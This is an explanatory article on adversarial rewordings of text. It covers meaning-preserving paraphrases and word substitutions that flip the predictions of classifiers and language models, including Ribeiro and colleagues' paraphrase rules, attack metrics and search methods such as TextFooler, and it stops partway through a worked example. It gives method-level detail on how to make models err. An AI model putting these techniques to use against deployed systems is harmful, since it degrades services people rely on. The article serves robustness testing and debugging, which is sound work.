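# Adversarial rewordings of text: finding them, filtering them, and training on them

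## What counts as a meaning-preserving adversarial example

An adversarial rewording is a change to a text that keeps its meaning for a human reader but turns a model's right answer into a wrong one. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) look for such rewordings to learn where a model depends on phrasing instead of content, and some then train the model on what they find. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives an example. A question-answering model read a paragraph about some high-profile cases in American schools, followed by the question "What has been the result of this publicity?" It correctly answered "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct". When "What has" was contracted to "What's", the model answered "teacher misconduct", which is wrong because the misconduct caused the publicity.

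Much of the research concerns a simpler kind of model, the text classifier. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes classification as "assigning a category to an input". A text classifier picks the category from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The correct category is the text's label, which a person has usually supplied. Developers divide their labelled texts into three parts. The model learns from the training data, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Developers use the validation data as they work to compare versions and choose settings. They use the test data only at the end, to calculate the final score.

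Ribeiro and colleagues searched for failures in the validation data, because fixing failures found in the test data would have spoiled their only remaining unbiased measure. They also explain why a model that scores well on held-out data can still fail. People usually gather held-out texts in the same way as the training texts, so the model is neither trained nor tested on the phrasings that other people would use.

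### The definition

Ribeiro and colleagues use the term "semantically equivalent adversary", or SEA. Write x for the original sentence, x′ for the altered one and f(x) for the model's prediction on x. Let SemEq(x, x′) equal 1 when the two sentences mean the same and 0 when they do not. Then:

SEA(x, x′) = 1 if SemEq(x, x′) = 1 and f(x) ≠ f(x′); otherwise SEA(x, x′) = 0.

This formula doesn't include the correct label, so a pair counts whether the model goes from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues started only from sentences the model got right, so every adversary caused a mistake. From here on, "adversarial rewording" has that narrower sense. If y is the correct label, then f(x) = y, f(x′) ≠ y, and a reader finds the same meaning in x and x′. The original sentence is the seed example, the change from right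 to wrong is a flip, and a procedure that searches for flips is an attack, even if the model's own developer runs it.

Checking whether f(x) differs from f(x′) is trivial for a classifier but harder for a model that writes free-form answers, where careless checking can count flips that didn't happen. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity of language models to wording comes from rigid answer matching, which marks a correct answer wrong because it uses a synonym. Translation needs a different criterion because there is no single correct output to compare with. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, ask that the change preserve the source sentence's meaning and destroy the translation's.

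### Small changes in pictures and in sentences

The idea of adversarial examples came from image recognition. A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change every number by an amount too small to see. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the standard case, in which a network recognises a panda and then misclassifies a second picture that looks identical. The size of the change is a distance between the two grids, which anyone can compute. If that distance is small enough, the picture still shows a panda, so nobody has to judge separately whether its meaning has changed.

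Sentences have no equivalent, because there is no step halfway between "film" and "films", and two different strings of text are never indistinguishable, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. The size of an edit also doesn't match the size of the change in meaning. Adding "not" changes only three letters but reverses a sentence's meaning. Changing one letter in the question about publicity, so that it begins "What haL been", also fools the question-answering model, but only by making the question nonsensical. A thorough paraphrase may share hardly a word with its original. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) avoided paraphrase altogether because they believed that most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

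Text attacks therefore require that a person read the same meaning in both versions, even if the change is visible. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) describes the bound this way and notes one partial exception, since readers tend to overlook letters in the wrong order and can miss a visible change. The drawback is that SemEq in the formula stands for a human judgement, which automatic similarity scores only approximate.

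### Four constraints

Morris and colleagues wanted a common way to define a successful attack, since each new attack came with its own definition. In their scheme, an attack has a goal, such as causing any wrong classification, and a set of constraints, each a yes-or-no test on the original and altered text. An altered text succeeds only if it reaches the goal and passes every constraint. They sort the constraints into four kinds and illustrate each with an altered version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

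| Constraint | What it demands | A version that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | The characters stay close to the original | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | The text looks as if nobody has altered it | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

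The "gonna" version is passable English and keeps the meaning. But "gonna" was first recorded in 1806, so a reader who expects Shakespeare would suspect tampering.

Adversarial rewordings must always meet the semantics constraint, but which other constraints matter depends on who is attacking and why. Someone disguising a plagiarised paper needs correct grammar. People who download a pirated document know that somebody has altered it and do not mind, so the non-suspicion constraint does not apply. Overlap constraints, such as a cap on the number of single-character edits, suit attacks that misspell words. They would rule out most paraphrases, and Morris and colleagues do not expect paraphrase attacks to meet them.

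Even that one does not guarantee that the old label is still correct, which is what a developer needs. Morris and colleagues give a counterexample themselves, in which the task is to decide whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label, in which case the classifier should change its prediction.

A rewording can also change what a text means without changing the correct answer. For example, adding an irrelevant sentence to a paragraph gives it new information but leaves the answer to a question about it unchanged. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) uses this looser standard. One language model reworded benchmark problems, and a second checked only whether a reader who saw each new version alone would reach the same answer. One rewording moves a sum about the thickness of four books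 into an artist's studio, which adds content but leaves the total at 188 mm.

Many failed rewordings change a text's meaning and, with it, the correct label. *TCAB* (2022), a large benchmark of attacks on text classifiers, includes a review in which an attack changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic". The review is now positive, so a classifier that labels it positive is right. Five crowdworkers judged each of 5,581 altered texts, and they found the original label still correct for 67.6% of the texts. The share was about 81% for abusive-language data and close to half for sentiment data. Many apparent successes against sentiment classifiers were therefore not classifier errors, and training on those texts with their original labels would add label noise (examples with wrong labels).

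### Oversensitivity and overstability

An oversensitive model changes its prediction when the meaning has not changed, as in the "What's" flip. An overstable model keeps its prediction even when a change in meaning has changed the right answer. Jia and Liang, who drew this contrast, illustrate overstability with two sentences, one in which Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 and one in which Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. An overstable model treats them as the same claim.

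In Jia and Liang's own experiment, models read a Wikipedia paragraph and had to name the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, John Elway. When Jia and Liang appended a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, one of the models switched its answer to Jeff Dean. They attribute the error to overstability, meaning that the model could not tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. The error resembles oversensitivity because the prediction changed while the correct answer stayed the same. Across sixteen models, sentences of this kind cut the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the given and the correct answer, from 75% to 36%.

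A test for one weakness can miss another. For example, a classifier that outputs "positive" for every text is useless, but no rewording will change its prediction. Wang and colleagues therefore treat two kinds of test as complementary. The prediction should stay the same after a change that preserves the label, and it should change to the new label after a small change that alters the label.

### Counting flips

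Two numbers describe how a model fares against an attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked seed examples on which the attack flips the model's answer. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test examples that the model still answers correctly after the attack. The denominators differ because, where the model is already wrong, there is no correct answer to flip. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025), which attacks classifiers of Bangla text, skips those examples. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explicitly defines success rate over the initially correct examples and accuracy over the whole set.

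Take 1,000 test sentences, of which a model classifies 900 correctly. The attack finds a flip for 540 of the 900. Its success rate is 540/900, or 60%. The model still gets 360 right, so accuracy under attack is 360/1,000, or 36%. In general:

accuracy under attack = ordinary accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Suppose a second model gets only 800 right before the attack and 440 of those wrong after it. The attack success rate is lower, at 55%, but accuracy under attack is again 36% because the model had fewer correct answers to begin with.

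One of the two measures can improve while the other gets worse, so reporting only one can mislead. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, trained GPT-2-medium, an older and fairly small language model, to detect gender bias in text, with and without earlier training on related data. The earlier training raised ordinary accuracy from 74.3% to 80.6%. Averaged over two attacks, it also raised the attacks' success rate from 45.2% to 49.1%, which is worse, but accuracy under attack improved slightly, from 40.8% to 41.0%.

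Both figures also depend on the number of rewordings tested per problem. Thakur and colleagues tested eight open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) with roughly 13 rewordings per problem, and the answers to 67.2% of problems changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A single rewording would have revealed only 30% of those cases, and five would have revealed 74%. One of the models, Phi-4, solved 93.4% of a sample of grade-school arithmetic problems in their original wording, but solved every version of only 38.2%. Its accuracy under attack, as defined above, is therefore 38.2%, and the attack's success rate is about 59%.

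Some of that 59% may be spurious. Language models did all the checking, and Thakur and colleagues did not compare the models' judgments with human ones. The most damaging of their 32 types of rewording breaks a problem into a series of smaller questions. They print an abridged example about books that omits the books' thicknesses, and Phi-4 replies that it lacks the information to answer. If the full version also omitted the thicknesses, Phi-4's reply was correct and the rewording did not preserve the problem's meaning.

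Human checks support the basic finding, though. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions. Annotators had checked about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed in 92–98% of cases that both versions asked exactly the same thing. Overall accuracy typically changed by five percentage points or less, but individual answers changed far more. On a set of factual questions, one small model scored 16.9% both on the original wording and by majority vote across the paraphrases, yet its grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) changed on 23.1% of the questions because gains cancelled losses in the overall score. Comparing average scores before and after paraphrasing is therefore a poor way to find flips. Neither study covers the strongest models of 2026, so the rates may not carry over to them.

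### Starting from right answers or from wrong ones

"Using the model's errors on validation data" can refer to two quite different procedures. One, used by Ribeiro and colleagues, takes examples that the model gets right and rewords them until it gets them wrong. This search produces the errors, and if a rewording keeps the meaning, the original example's label normally still applies, so no new labeling is needed.

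The other procedure is to collect examples the model already gets wrong and identify what they have in common. Naik and colleagues did this in 2018 for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. According to Wang and colleagues, they sampled misclassified examples, sorted them by the likely reason for the error, and built a new test set around those reasons. The new examples need not preserve the meaning of any seed, so someone has to label them. They can also expose a different kind of fault, such as an inability to handle negation or arithmetic however the sentence is phrased.

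The choice also determines how many problems there are to work with. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B solved 474 of the 500 arithmetic problems in Thakur and colleagues' sample, which leaves plenty of seeds for rewording but only 26 errors to study. Mistral-7B, a weaker model, solved only 45 of 500 harder mathematics problems, and for each of those 45, at least one rewording made it fail. But it also solved at least one reworded version of 188 of the 455 problems it had originally failed. Some of those successes will be luck, since the model had so many attempts at each problem, but some of the original failures were probably due to the wording rather than a lack of skill.

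## Finding paraphrases and general rules that flip predictions on validation data

Ribeiro and colleagues find semantically equivalent adversaries (SEAs) with a program that paraphrases each correctly answered validation example and runs the model on the results. The program then generalises the edits that flip predictions into search-and-replace rules, called semantically equivalent adversarial rules (SEARs), such as "replace *color* with *colour*". It picks a short list of these rules for a person to check. The procedure uses only the model's answers, so it also works when the developer cannot see inside the model.

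### Paraphrasing by translation

If two English sentences translate into the same French sentence, they probably mean the same thing. Mallinson, Sennrich and Lapata (2017), in *Paraphrasing Revisited with Neural Machine Translation*, built a paraphrasing program on this idea. It translates an English sentence into a second language, the pivot, and then translates the result back into English. Relying on a single pivot sentence is risky, because languages rarely match sentence for sentence, and the return trip cannot restore what the French version left out. The program therefore keeps several of the most probable translations, F₁ to F_K, and writes the new English sentence one word at a time, averaging over all of them:

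P(next word) = Σᵢ P(Fᵢ | x) × P(next word | Fᵢ, words so far)

More probable translations get more weight, which limits the effect of one bad translation. With two pivot languages, the program averages the two results. Multiplying the probabilities of all the words gives P(x′ | x), the probability of the paraphrase x′ given the original x.

Ribeiro and colleagues used Portuguese and French as pivots. They chose not to compare embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) because such comparisons do not explicitly penalise unnatural sentences. A translation system has learned to produce fluent English, so it tends to assign low probabilities to garbled paraphrases.

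These probabilities follow human judgement only roughly. Mallinson and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 26,455 pairs of words and phrases, each rated by five people. The best pair of pivots, German and Czech, reached a rank correlation of 0.53 (1 would mean the program and the raters ranked the pairs identically), compared with 0.41 for an older phrase-based method. Ribeiro and colleagues also had much less training data, with one million sentence pairs for their French system against 39 million for Mallinson and colleagues.

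### Scoring a paraphrase

P(x′ | x) is not comparable from one sentence to the next. All the possible paraphrases of a sentence share a total probability of 1, so a sentence with many good paraphrases gives each of them a small share. In the slides for their conference talk, Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the problem with two short texts:

| Original | Candidate | Probability | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|
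| good movie | good movie | 0.35 | 1 |
| good movie | good film | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| good movie | great movie | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| good | good | 0.70 | 1 |
| good | great | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| good | excellent | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Changing "good" to "great" has a probability of 0.20 in one case and 0.10 in the other, although the edit is the same. A cut-off of 0.15 would accept it for "good" and reject it for "good movie". The remedy is to divide by the probability that the program returns the original sentence unchanged:

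S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

Both versions of the edit now score 0.29. The minimum caps the score at 1 when a paraphrase is more probable than the original.

A paraphrase counts as equivalent, so that SemEq(x, x′) = 1, if its score is at least a threshold τ. To set τ, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge whether candidate adversaries meant the same as their originals. They chose τ = 0.0008, the value that best separated the candidates judged equivalent from the rest, as measured by entropy.

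A paraphrase can therefore pass even if it is 1,250 times less probable than the original sentence. The threshold is low partly because a sentence's probability is a product over its words, so one or two unusual words shrink it a great deal. Even so, the threshold is lenient. The slides also list "movie good" as a paraphrase of "good movie", with a probability of 0.001. Its score of about 0.003 is enough to pass.

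The program generates paraphrases by beam search, which builds sentences word by word and keeps only the most probable partial versions. It runs the model on them until the answer changes or the score falls below τ. In one example, a model looked at a picture and answered "pink" to the question "What color is the tray?" It answered "green" to each of these four versions, listed from the highest score to the lowest:

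- What colour is the tray?
- Which color is the tray?
- What color is it?
- How color is tray?

Ribeiro and colleagues consider the "colour" and "Which" versions equivalent to the original. They accept "What color is it?" as close enough to be useful and reject the last version as ungrammatical.

This search is trial and error, as Nie (2019) points out in a Stanford reading-group post about the method. Nothing steers it towards paraphrases that are likely to fool the model. Attacks that use gradients, which measure how the model's output responds to small changes in the input, are more directed, but they require access to the model's internals.

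### From single flips to rules

A developer who receives thousands of separate flips may not read them all or notice what they have in common. A rule covers many flips. It has the form a → c and replaces the first occurrence of a in a sentence with c. For example, the rule (movie → film) turns "Great movie!" into "Great film!".

To propose rules, the program compares each flipped paraphrase with its original and finds the shortest continuous stretch of words that differs. For "What color is it?" and "Which color is it?", this gives (What → Which), which is too broad because it also turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". The program therefore proposes versions that include the neighbouring word, such as (What color → Which color). This rule avoids the error but applies only to "What color", so the program also replaces words with their part of speech. The resulting rule, (What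 NOUN → Which NOUN), applies to "What color", "What kind" and "What time", but not to "What is he doing?".

A filter then removes rules that change meaning too often. The program applies each rule to the validation sentences and requires that

E[SemEq(x, r(x))] ≥ 1 − δ,

where r(x) is the sentence after the rule has changed it and E is the average over sentences. With δ = 0.1, at least 90% of the altered sentences must count as equivalent. The rule (What → Which) fails this test. The judge of equivalence here is the same score S and the same threshold, so a mistake that the scorer makes consistently will pass the filter as well.

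### Choosing a short list

Many rules survive, and many of them overlap. Ribeiro and colleagues assume that a person will look at only B rules, and they look for the set R of that size which maximises

Σₓ max over r in R of S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x)).

As before, SEA is 1 for a flip that keeps the meaning and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by S gives more weight to flips whose rewording stays closer to the original meaning. The inner maximum counts each example only once, using the best rule that flips it, so a second rule that flips the same examples adds little.

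Finding the best set of rules is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. But the objective is submodular, which means that the gain from adding a given rule never increases as the set grows. If adding a rule also never lowers the objective, a greedy method that always adds the rule with the largest gain reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

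Suppose there are four validation questions, three candidate rules and room for two. In this invented example, each cell gives S if the rule flips the answer and 0 if it does not:

| Question | What NOUN → Which NOUN | What color → Which color | color → colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| What color is the tray? | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| What color is the bus? | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| What kind of floor is it? | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
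| Where is the brightest color? | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The greedy method first picks (What NOUN → Which NOUN), which has the largest total. Adding (What color → Which color) would then gain 0, because it produces the same two sentences again. Adding the spelling rule would gain 0.7, because it raises the tray question from 0.8 to 0.9 and adds the brightest-color question at 0.6. The method therefore picks the spelling rule, although it had the lowest total of the three on its own. The final score is 3.0.

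The search can be slow. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues found that the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of examples. Generating rules from 9,999 validation examples took them more than two months. A sample of 1,000 took about a day, but the rules were less effective.

### The rules and their flip rates

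Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on three models. One answered questions about a paragraph, one answered multiple-choice questions about a picture, and one classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The percentages below are out of the validation examples that each model originally answered correctly. In the rules, WP stands for a pronoun such as "what" or "who", VBZ for a present-tense verb such as "is" or "has", and ADV for an adverb such as "where".

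| Task | Rule | Flipped | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph questions | ? → ?? | 3% | "How long is the Rhine??": from 1,230 km to more than 1,050,000 |
| Paragraph questions | What VBZ → What's | 2% | "What's a Hauptlied?": from "main hymn" to "Veni redemptor gentium" |
| Paragraph questions | What VERB → So what VERB | 2% | "So what is a new trend in teaching?": from "Co-teaching" to "educational institutions" |
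| Picture questions | What NOUN → Which NOUN | 3.9% | "Which kind of floor is it?": from wood to marble |
| Picture questions | WP VBZ → WP's | 3.3% | "Who's holding the baby?": from woman to man |
| Picture questions | color → colour | 2.2% | "What colour is the tray?": from pink to green |
| Picture questions | ADV is → ADV's | 2.1% | "Where's the jet?": from sky to airport |
| Film reviews | is → was | 4% | "Ray Charles was legendary.": from positive to negative |
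| Film reviews | movie → film | 2% | "Yeah, the film pretty much sucked.": from negative to positive |

The 1,050,000 in the Rhine answer is the population of Cologne, which the same paragraph mentions. Some of the rules point to a cause. The training questions for the picture model all began with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How", so none began with "Which". Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the "colour" failures come from the American origin of the data. Together the four rules for picture questions flip more than 10% of the predictions.

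The rule (is → was) changes the time a sentence refers to. This is acceptable here because a review's sentiment does not normally depend on tense, but it would be a poor rule for a model that answers questions about history.

A rule's flip rate depends on both how often the rule applies and how often the model fails when it does. Nie makes this point about (color → colour), which has a flip rate of 2.2%. If only 2.2% of the questions contained the word "color", the rule would be flipping the prediction for every one of them. Developers can use the overall rate to estimate how much harm to expect in use, but a rule with a low rate can still identify a word that the model handles very badly.

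Work on newer models that answer questions about images suggests that rules of this kind miss many rewordings that flip answers. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested nine models on questions about chest X-rays and found flip rates from 3% to 37%, counting any change between yes and no as a flip. Swapping in a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", changed the answer in only 6–8% of cases. Restructuring the sentence changed it in 10–15%, and changing the framing, for example from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?", changed it in 25–35%. Some of the flips caused by framing may be reasonable, since "any sign" arguably sets a lower bar. Even so, a search that mostly swaps words would find the kind of change that flips these models' answers least often.

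The choice of paraphrases can also hide failures. Faghih and colleagues tested language models on reworded questions, but kept only paraphrases that shared less than 80% of their words with the original. They would have discarded "What colour is the tray?" because it shares exactly four of its five words with the American version. A study with this filter can find many flips and still miss those caused by British spelling.

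### Crowd workers against the automatic search

To test whether people could do as well without the program, Ribeiro and colleagues took 100 correctly answered examples from the picture task and 100 from the film-review task. For each example, three crowd workers each had ten attempts to write a version that kept the meaning but changed the model's answer, and they saw immediately whether each attempt had worked. Each worker then chose the successful version closest in meaning to the original. The researchers compared these with the program's highest-scoring adversary for the same example. In a third condition, workers chose the version closest in meaning from the program's top five.

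A separate group of at least ten workers rated each submission from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (exactly the same meaning). It counted as equivalent if the median rating was at least 4. With three workers per example, this gave 300 comparisons per task. The table shows how often each approach produced a flip that the raters accepted:

| Task | Worker writes | Program's top choice | Worker picks from program's top five |
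|---|---|---|---|
| Picture questions | 34% | 36% | 45% |
| Film reviews | 25% | 26% | 33% |

The program did about as well as a person working alone, but the workers had only ten attempts, while the program could continue until its scores fell below τ. The larger difference is between the last two columns. The search often ranked a bad rewording above a good one it had found, and a person could correct this by reading five sentences.

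People and the program also found different rewordings. In about a third of the comparisons between a worker's own version and the program's top choice, only one succeeded. The program made smaller edits, averaging 6.2 character changes for picture questions and 9.0 for reviews, compared with 18.1 and 43.3 for the workers. It changed "Where are the men?" to "Where are the males?", which no worker thought of. Workers rebuilt whole sentences, turning "Also great directing and photography" into "Photography and directing were on point". They also used the picture; one expanded "How many suitcases?" to ask about suitcases sitting on the shelf. The program has no access to the picture, and translation tends to preserve sentence structure. Translation was also inaccurate for long texts, so Ribeiro and colleagues limited the method to single sentences.

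### Experts writing rules and experts vetting them

In the other study, Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students, graduates and professors to write search-and-replace rules that caused as many mistakes as possible without changing the meaning of the text. All the participants had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or NLP. They could browse the validation data, alter examples and see at once how many mistakes each rule caused. They could submit at most ten rules per task, and the suggested time was about 15 minutes per task.

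The same experts then vetted 20 generated rules per task, one at a time. The *Supplementary Materials for ACL 2018 Paper* (2018) say the experts had thorough instructions to answer "Yes" only if a rule preserved the meaning. Whenever an expert rejected a rule, the program recalculated the rest of the list. If an expert accepted more than ten rules, only the first ten counted.

| | Picture questions | Film reviews |
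|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions flipped by the experts' own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Flipped by the generated rules they accepted | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Flipped by both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent vetting generated rules | 10.1 | 5.4 |

The accepted rules caused three to five times as many mistakes as the rules the experts wrote themselves, and vetting them took the experts less time than writing their own. This comparison excludes computing time, which can be long. Part of the experts' difficulty was technical. Rules with part-of-speech tags apply to more text, but only half of the experts tried one for questions about pictures, and only 36% did for reviews. The experts also had to guess where the model was weak, while the program could find out by running the model thousands of times.

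People can write much better rules by hand when they have more time and know the data. Thorne and colleagues wrote 61 rules for a fact-checking task after studying the most common sentence patterns in its training data. Their rules caused more errors than the generated ones, and a larger share of the rewritten texts were correct. The comparison somewhat favors the handwritten rules, though, because 42 of the 61 negated the claim and changed its label, which a paraphrasing method cannot do.

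### How much checking the rules need

The experts reviewed 20 generated rules for each task, all of which had passed the automatic filter requiring 90% equivalence. On average, they accepted 17.32 of the rules for film reviews but only 8.69 of those for picture questions, rejecting more than half.

The rejected rules show where the scorer goes wrong. One replaced "on" with "in", so that "What is on?" became "What is in?". Another replaced plural verbs with "is", giving "Where is the water bottles?". A third deleted "on" after a verb, leaving "What are the planes parked?". Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the scorer penalises preposition changes too little and favours common words. Such errors probably matter less for film reviews, because a negative review usually stays negative when a preposition changes, while asking what is in the table instead of on it changes the answer.

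Without this kind of vetting, the rules can produce many faulty examples, as Thorne and colleagues found. They ran the method on systems that decide whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a short claim, and they describe no step in which people approved the generated rules. They checked about 100 altered claims from each set of rules for grammar and a correct label. The share that was correct was 62.5% for rules from the full validation set, 55% for rules from the smaller sample, and 50% for rules borrowed from Ribeiro and colleagues' film-review model. With samples of 100, each figure could be off by about ten percentage points, but all three are far below 90%.

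Typical faults were replacing "a" with "the" and deleting "only". Both edits can change whether a claim is true. For example, changing "a producer of the film" to "the producer of the film" implies that the film had only one. Thorne and colleagues also used the same probability ratio to score paraphrases in a separate attack. They found that sentences full of repeated words could score extremely high, so they discarded the top quarter of the scores as well as the bottom quarter.

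To account for such faults, they multiply the average error rate that an attack causes by the share of its texts that are correct, and call the result potency. The best set of generated rules caused an error rate of 57.8%, but its potency was 36.2%, lower than the 43.5% for unaltered claims.

Writing the rules by hand does not remove the problem. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier research, each pairing a type of edit with its expected effect on the answer. For example, repeating a question mark should have no effect. They ran 36 of the relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, and on average 18% of the tests failed. When they examined 937 failures by hand, only about 60% were real faults. One of the 36 relations resubmits the same input unchanged, and it failed 10% of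 the time, compared with 17% for paraphrasing. Some apparent flips therefore probably have nothing to do with wording, although the two figures cover different mixes of tasks and Cho and colleagues do not consider this instability a major concern.

Checking rules takes less work than checking sentences. The extra question mark flipped 202 answers, and a person can approve or reject all of those rewordings with one decision. But that decision also covers sentences the person has not read, so approving a rule that preserves meaning nine times in ten also lets through the one rewording in ten that changes it. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained their models using only rules that at least 20 of the 26 experts had accepted, which left 16 for film reviews and 4 for picture questions. The mistakes caused by those rules became much rarer.

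## Searching for word substitutions that flip a prediction

Many attacks replace single words with near-synonyms. After each replacement, they check the model's confidence in the correct label, then build on the replacements that lower it most. Their search is therefore more guided than that of Ribeiro and colleagues' translation method, but they need the model's confidence scores as well as its answers.

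### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, present a software library that builds every attack from four parts:

- The goal function decides from the model's output whether the attack has succeeded, for example by causing any wrong label or by changing every word of a translation.
- The transformation generates altered versions of the text, for example by swapping in synonyms.
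- The constraints reject versions that fail a test, such as a grammar check.
- The search method chooses which of the remaining versions to run the model on, and which to alter further.

The library contains 16 published attacks rebuilt in this way. One is PWWS, which Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. In TextAttack's version, any wrong label counts as success, the synonyms come from the WordNet database, and the search tries them in ranked order. The only constraints forbid changing the same word twice and changing stop words (very common words such as "the"). This version doesn't check the meaning of the finished sentence, so whether that meaning is preserved depends on the quality of the synonyms.

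### Too many combinations to try

Suppose a text has N words and each has M possible substitutes. Each position then has M + 1 options, including the original word. Leaving out the unchanged text, the number of variants is

(M + 1)^N − 1.

A ten-word sentence with five substitutes for each word has 6¹⁰ − 1 = 60,466,175 variants. Testing them all at 1,000 model runs a second would take about 17 hours. A twenty-word sentence would have about 3.7 quadrillion variants, and testing them would take more than 100,000 years. Constraints remove many variants, but some attacks consider up to 50 substitutes per word.

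Attacks therefore use heuristics, which test a small number of promising variants. Most rank a variant x′ by the score 1 − F_y(x′), where F_y is the probability the model assigns to the correct label y. A higher score means the model is closer to a mistake. Because a heuristic can miss flips, a failed attack does not prove that the model would withstand every substitution.

### Where the substitutes come from

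WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS pools the lists without working out which sense the sentence uses. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) give the example "I highly recommend it". For "recommend", WordNet offers "commend", which fits, but also "urge", which belongs to another sense. They found only about a fifth of PWWS's substitutions in a set of news texts were synonyms in the right sense.

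One of Ren and colleagues' examples has a similar fault. PWWS changed "this movie was funny as hell" to "laughable as hell", and the classifier switched from positive to negative. "Laughable" usually means ridiculous, so the new label is not clearly an error. PWWS also replaces names. It may replace a place name with the one that appears most often in texts from other categories, which can change what a news story is about.

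Other attacks choose substitutes from a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space, where related words lie close together. Ordinary embeddings often put opposites such as "good" and "bad" near each other, because they appear in similar sentences. Counter-fitted embeddings correct this by pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart. But a word still has the same neighbours in every sentence, so a substitute may fit the wrong sense of the word. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, point out that "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor" might become "broke".

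Masked language models, of which BERT (Google, 2018) is the best known, learn to predict a hidden word from the words around it. Their suggestions usually fit the grammar but can reverse the meaning. If the attack hides "good" in "the food was good", BERT may suggest "bad". Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack, BAE, therefore uses an automatic similarity score to discard suggestions that make the sentence too different from the original.

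*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the word visible instead of hiding it. If "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", the remaining words don't indicate whether it was "cat" or "dog". Leaving the word visible tends to keep BERT's suggestions closer to the original. It also saves time, since one run of BERT gives suggestions for every position. For sentiment tasks, *BERT-ATTACK* also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

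Several of these methods handle names and dates badly, because different names or dates appear in similar contexts without being interchangeable. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, found that all three attacks they compared swapped one name or date for another. Melbourne was replaced with other Australian cities, and one attack changed the day of a Senate vote from Wednesday to Thursday.

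### TextFooler on a short review

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which uses counter-fitted embeddings and a greedy search. One of their examples is a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The model under attack is an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes text word by word.

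TextFooler first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word in turn, runs the model on what remains, and calculates

I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w).

TextFooler scores a word's importance by how much the original label's score drops when the word is deleted. If the deletion changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score. It skips stop words. For example, if the model gives "negative" a score of 0.95 for the full review, 0.70 without "contrived", 0.80 without "totally" and 0.86 without "situations", the importance scores are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.09, so TextFooler tries to replace "contrived" first.

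Next, TextFooler collects up to 50 of the closest neighbours of "contrived" and keeps those that are the same part of speech. It puts each into the review, discards any that lower the sentence's similarity score too far, and runs the model on the rest. If any candidates flip the prediction, it chooses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most and moves on to the next word.

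The replacements below come from Jin and colleagues' example, but their order and the scores are invented:

| Replacement | Score for "negative" afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
| contrived → engineered | 0.78 |
| totally → fully | 0.62 |
| situations → circumstances | 0.45 |

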